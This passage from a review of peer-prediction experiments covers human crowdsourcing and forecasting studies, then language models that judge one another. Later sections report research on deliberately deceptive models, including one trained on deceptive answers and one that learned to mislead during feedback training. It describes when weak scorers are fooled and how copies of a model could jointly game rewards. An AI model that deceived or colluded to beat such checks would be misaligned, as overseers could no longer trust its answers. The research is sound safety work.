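The first objection matters more for the comparison with flat pay, whose main weakness is that it doesn't reward effort. The players with flat pay also couldn't coordinate because they saw no one else's claims, so the payment rule may explain only part of the difference. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that playing repeatedly with the same partners may have created further equilibria, and suggest drawing new partners for every round. The experiment is good evidence against paying small, fixed groups for agreement while showing them each other's reports,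 but much weaker evidence about what happens when a requester hides the reports and draws peers from a large pool.

### Grading that takes some work

In *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016) tested incentives on a task in which carelessness saves time. Students on an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university, graded parts of one another's quizzes using the correct solutions. Teaching assistants graded the same work to provide an answer key. The students earned bonus points towards their course grade in one of three ways: a constant bonus, output agreement (a bonus for matching a random peer's grade), or the Peer Truth Serum. This version of the serum calculated the frequency of each grade from the students' own reports, so nobody had to know it in advance.

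Three groups of students took turns with the three rules over three quizzes. In the first two quizzes, each student graded four partial solutions, and the rules made no significant difference. For the third quiz, the researchers raised the number to ten:

| Rule | Students | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| Peer Truth Serum | 16 | 6.9% |
| Output agreement | 16 | 10.5% |
| Constant bonus | 14 | 12.0% |

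The serum's advantage was statistically significant over both output agreement (p = 0.026) and the constant bonus (p = 0.0497), which did not differ significantly from each other.

These results are encouraging but fragile. Neither would remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons, which lowers the cutoff from 0.05 to about 0.017. Each rule also applied to only one group in the third quiz, so a group with unusually careful graders could have produced the same pattern. The pattern fits the idea that incentives matter more when there is more work to skip, but the researchers increased the workload after seeing no difference in the earlier quizzes.

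Some other experiments favour payments that depend on peers. Radanovic and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang and Fu in which workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for agreeing with a random peer improved accuracy more than a comparison with known answers did. Gao and colleagues cite a survey by John and others that used the Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage psychologists to be honest about questionable research practices. These psychologists admitted to more such practices than a control group did. Being honest took effort in the counting task and was embarrassing in the survey, but it was neither difficult nor embarrassing in the candy game.

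Researchers can also apply payment rules to old data. Shnayder and Parkes did this in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, using three million peer assessments from edX, a provider of online courses. Such simulations can measure how much payments would vary and how strongly they would reward effort. But the students weren't offered these payments when they graded, so researchers can't tell from the data how they would have responded to them.

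### A week of forecasts

Forecasting offers a cleaner test, because forecasts can later be checked against what happened. In *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020) asked 891 Mechanical Turk workers to forecast 18 events over seven days in October 2018. The questions covered sport, entertainment, politics and the economy. One asked whether the price of Bitcoin would exceed $6,500 on the final day. Workers could revise their forecasts at any time.

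Each worker belonged to one of four groups. Workers in the first group received a quadratic score for accuracy once the answers were known. Those in the second received a daily payment from Correlated Agreement, the rule that rewards related reports on the same question and deducts for related reports on different ones. Those in the third received the accuracy score and learned each day which quarter of the workers their peer score put them in. Those in the fourth received half of their expected pay from the accuracy score and half from Correlated Agreement.

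To use Correlated Agreement, the researchers sorted forecasts into ten ranges and used data from an earlier forecasting project to decide which ranges should count as matching. They compared each worker with 100 others and averaged the results, which made pay less dependent on luck. Workers in all four groups could expect to earn about four cents per question per day, or about $5 over the week.

Daily peer-based payments led workers in the second and fourth groups to update their forecasts more often, return on more days and make larger changes than those who had to wait for the accuracy score. Workers who learned their rank but received no extra pay returned less often overall, although the 75 most active made more updates than the most active workers in the first group.

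The extra activity didn't produce better forecasts. The average final scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy score only | 0.725 |
| Daily peer payments only | 0.720 |
| Accuracy score with daily rank | 0.726 |
| Both kinds of payment | 0.717 |

The differences between these averages were not significant. Mandal and colleagues then combined the forecasts within each group. Under some methods of combining forecasts, the two groups with daily peer payments did significantly worse on easy questions and on fast-changing ones. The researchers suspect that the daily payments encouraged needless changes to forecasts that were already good. They recommend showing people their rank instead, and expect this to help more over longer periods.

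In the experiment, workers who received only peer-based payments forecast about as well as workers paid for accuracy. No group received a fixed fee, so the experiment does not show whether either kind of payment made forecasts more accurate than a fixed fee would have.

### Can reviewers predict other reviewers?

Both versions of the Bayesian Truth Serum depend on people's ability to predict what others will say. *PeerBTS* (Lyon, Lev and Mattei, 2026) uses such predictions in a system for conferences whose authors review one another's papers. The system accepts most papers based on their reviews and fills a few remaining places by a lottery that gives better odds to authors who scored well under the robust Bayesian Truth Serum.

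The lottery is meant to reward effort. Lyon and colleagues prove that if a system collects only reviews, treats all reviewers alike and gives them no reason to misreport, it can't also give them a reason to work. An author who cares only about her own paper gains nothing by reading the others, since her reviews don't affect her paper's chances.

At a workshop with 53 submissions and 60 reviewers, each reviewer looked briefly at six random papers before the main reviews and predicted the average score each would receive. The predictions were off by an average of 0.69 points on a five-point scale. A third of the reviewers had an average error below 0.25 points, and about 90% were below 1 point.

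Lyon and colleagues conclude that reviewers can make accurate predictions and that they differ enough in skill for a system to reward the best. But they don't compare the reviewers' errors with those of someone who predicts the same typical score for every paper without reading any. If most papers received similar scores, that person might do nearly as well. The study also reports no payment or prize for good predictions, so it tests how well reviewers can predict, not how they respond to incentives.

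The incentive may be weak. In simulations, even under favourable settings, accurate predictors earned only about 20% more from the lottery than people who guessed. Giving more places to the lottery also meant accepting more papers that were not among the best.

### Language models that judge one another

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, apply peer prediction to language models that judge another model's answers:

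1. A "generator" receives a question and an instruction to answer it either correctly or incorrectly.
2. Several "discriminators", built on different base models, each label the answer correct or incorrect.
3. After at least four questions, the system compares every pair of discriminators with the determinant rule. Each discriminator's reward is the sum of its results against all the others.
4. Each discriminator shifts probability towards the labels that raise its reward.
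5. The generator earns a reward if the majority's label agrees with the instruction it received.

Step 4 uses online mirror descent, which multiplies each label's probability by an exponential factor. The factor is larger for labels that do more to raise the expected reward. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. If both labels start at 0.50 and the exponent for "incorrect" is larger by 0.2, the probability of "incorrect" rises to 0.55. The system changes only these probabilities, so the models don't need to be retrained.

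Chen and colleagues report that this improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods, on tests that included school science and graduate-level questions. Models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) matched or beat some with 65 billion. These gains could come from the rewards, from combining the judgments of several models, or from both, since combining judgments can raise accuracy even without rewards.

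Chen and colleagues also prove that the discriminators' behaviour converges to a truthful equilibrium. But the determinant rule gives the same reward if all the discriminators reverse their labels, so it can't by itself make them report truthfully. Chen and colleagues therefore keep each policy close to a reference policy, such as truthful reporting. In practice, they suggest starting with a model that already reports truthfully and limiting how far each update can move it, so the method is better suited to judges that are already honest than to dishonest ones.

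In explaining the rule, they mistakenly say that the payment is never negative. This is true only of its expected value when the judges are honest. Individual payments are often negative, which makes the reward noisy when there are few questions.

### Scoring an answer by what it helps to predict

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a different rule that also works for long written answers. It involves three models: a source, whose answer the system is scoring; a target, which answers the same question; and an "expert", which can be much weaker than both. The expert estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without and then with the source's answer in view. The source's score is

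log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer doubles the probability of the target's answer, the source earns log 2, or about 0.69. If it halves the probability, the source loses the same amount. The system repeats this for different pairs of models and adds up the results.

This resembles the rule of Miller and colleagues, which also turns a report into a forecast of a peer's report. Here the expert makes the forecast, so the requester doesn't have to know the base rate or anybody's accuracy. If the expert understands the running example and the peer is honest, an evaluator with a "defective" reading expects a score of 0.037 for reporting it and −0.036 for saying "sound". If everybody always says "sound" and the expert knows this, every evaluator scores zero, because the expert can already predict each report with certainty.

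Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher expected score. If their priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the system draws enough participants and experts at random from the same varied population.

They then tested whether the score could repair a dishonest model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They collected new answers from four copies of the original model, instructing one to deceive, and scored them with an expert model about a sixtieth of the size. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the dishonest model to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers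 only to measure the results.

This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a language model to grade each answer from 1 to 10, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters. But the same training had little effect on the original model, so the experiment is evidence that the score can undo deliberate deception, not that it makes an ordinary model more truthful.

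### When a weaker expert works better

Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model, with up to 27 billion parameters, and measured how well scores from peer prediction and from graders separated the two. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times as large. Graders, which usually need to be able to recognise a good answer, did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

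They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror who hears from an informant. A capable juror can predict the target's answer without much help, so the informant's honesty makes little difference. A weak juror depends on the informant, so a misleading answer harms the prediction more and receives a much lower score.

The detailed results are less regular. The table gives the share of questions on which the honest version scored higher than the deceptive one. Guessing would give 50%. The number in each model's name is its parameter count, in billions (B) or millions (M).

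| Expert | Judging Mistral-7B | Judging Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 80% |
| SmolLM-360M | 72% | 79% |

Small experts did well in both columns, but the 3-billion-parameter expert did worse than guessing against one model, and a full-sized expert did about as well as the small ones against the other. The choice of expert seems to matter in ways that size doesn't explain. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a few questions with known answers and keeping the best. This is sensible, but the requester still needs some answers to do it.

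The method also works better in some subjects than in others. Across mathematics topics, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80. In the humanities it was 0.02, and in general knowledge it was −0.56, meaning that less accurate models tended to score higher. When a strong grader is available, it may be a better choice than peer prediction. In a test of whether individual answers were correct, the grader with 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.24 with the truth, compared with 0.19 for the best peer-prediction expert.

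### What a payment means for a model

For a model in training, a payment is a number that determines which answers become more likely. The model can't decline the work, so a penalty doesn't drive it away as it might a human evaluator. Adding the same amount to every payment has no effect on training.

The size of the rewards affects training in some methods but not in others. Qiu and colleagues train on ranked pairs of answers, so multiplying every score by ten would produce the same pairs. In the system of Chen and colleagues, multiplying the rewards by ten makes every update ten times as large. A requester who uses people has to pay them enough to cover their effort, while one who trains a model has to keep the updates small enough for learning to remain stable.

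A truthful equilibrium also offers less protection, because it only means that no evaluator gains by changing alone, and training can change many at once. Copies of one model that receive the same update change together, and a group can profit from a joint change that wouldn't help a member who made it alone. Groups in the candy game came to earn more than honest players in this way.

Subtracting the expert's original prediction removes the reward for phrases that appear in every answer. It wouldn't remove the reward for a habit that changes from question to question, if it changes in the same way across the copies and the expert can't predict the change. Such a habit would work like judging essays by their length. Qiu and colleagues trained the model on answers they had already collected and scored, so it couldn't try new answers and learn what raised its score. Repeated rounds of scoring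 and training would be a harder test.

Whether honest answers score higher also depends on how the other participants behave. When Qiu and colleagues used four copies of a model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones if at least half of the copies were deceptive. Training on those scores would have taught the model to deceive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when half of the copies were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three of the four were. In the experiment that restored the model's accuracy, three of the four copies were honest.

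### Models that learned from the same data

Language models often learn from overlapping collections of text, so they may share misconceptions. The determinant rule rewards this. In the earlier example with misleading items, two honest evaluators both say "defective" on 12.25% of items instead of 10%, while each of them still says it on 26%. The expected payment is proportional to the square of the first share minus the square of the second:

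(0.1225 − 0.26²)² / (0.10 − 0.26²)² ≈ 2.9

The evaluators therefore earn almost three times as much, although none of them is more accurate.

Even when models share errors, the determinant rule gives each one a reason to report what it perceives. Qiu and colleagues likewise define honesty as reporting one's own answer. But reporting a misconception that all the models hold also counts as honest and scores well. In Chen and colleagues' system, the majority's label then guides the generator, which could learn the misconception too.

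Adding more models helps only if they make different errors. The guarantee for models with different priors assumes they are drawn independently from a varied population, but ten models trained on much the same text may behave more like two or three independent ones. In the Colombian law test, models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

Qiu and colleagues checked that their score measures more than similarity. They repeated the test with honest and deceptive participants from three model families, with equal numbers of each, and found the same advantage for weak experts. They also found similar trends with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. But they didn't vary how much training data the participants shared, and deceiving on instruction is different from sharing a false belief.

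### Weighted majorities are mostly untested on people

None of these experiments gave one human evaluator a heavier vote than another because of her record. The weighted rules described earlier have had other kinds of test:

| Rule or system | Who voted | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| DeepThought | Simulated users | Wrong verdicts under attack |
| Influence limiter | Simulated pollution sensors | Damage from false reports |
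| EscRepVote | Language-model agents | Removal of bad agents |
| MiniRep | Language models | Accuracy under attack |
| Bittensor | Real validators | How pay relates to stake and consensus |
| Delegation experiments | People | Accuracy of group decisions |

Only the last two involve real participants. The Bittensor data cover votes weighted by stake and include no comparison with another rule. The delegation experiments tested votes that people chose to hand over, not votes that a requester weighted by past accuracy.

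The nearest test of a pooled reference is the proofreading experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which everyone's findings counted equally.

In *InfiCoEvalChain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system that divides 100 tokens among people who run standard tests on language models, according to how close their scores are to the median. They report a standard deviation of 0.28 for a model's score over ten runs, compared with 1.67 on a coding test under conventional methods. This measures how stable the scores are when many computers contribute, not whether the payments keep people honest. Evaluators could skip the tests and submit the model's published score, and if enough of them did so, their scores would all be close to the median.

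So the claim that people become more honest when a requester pays them for matching a reputation-weighted majority rests on theory, and so does the prediction that they will hide rare defects if matches on both answers pay the same. Groups in the candy game drifted towards the more common answer, which fits the prediction about rare defects, but the game's two answers were almost equally common. None of these experiments tested whether the fear of losing reputation keeps people from lying when they have a stake in the verdict.

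*Paying for the Truth* describes an experiment in India in which farmers reported on their neighbours, knowing that their reports would help decide who won cash prizes. The experiment compared payments based on later checks with payments based on other farmers' reports. A similar experiment could test the effect of reputation by giving more weight to reports from farmers whose earlier reports had proved accurate.
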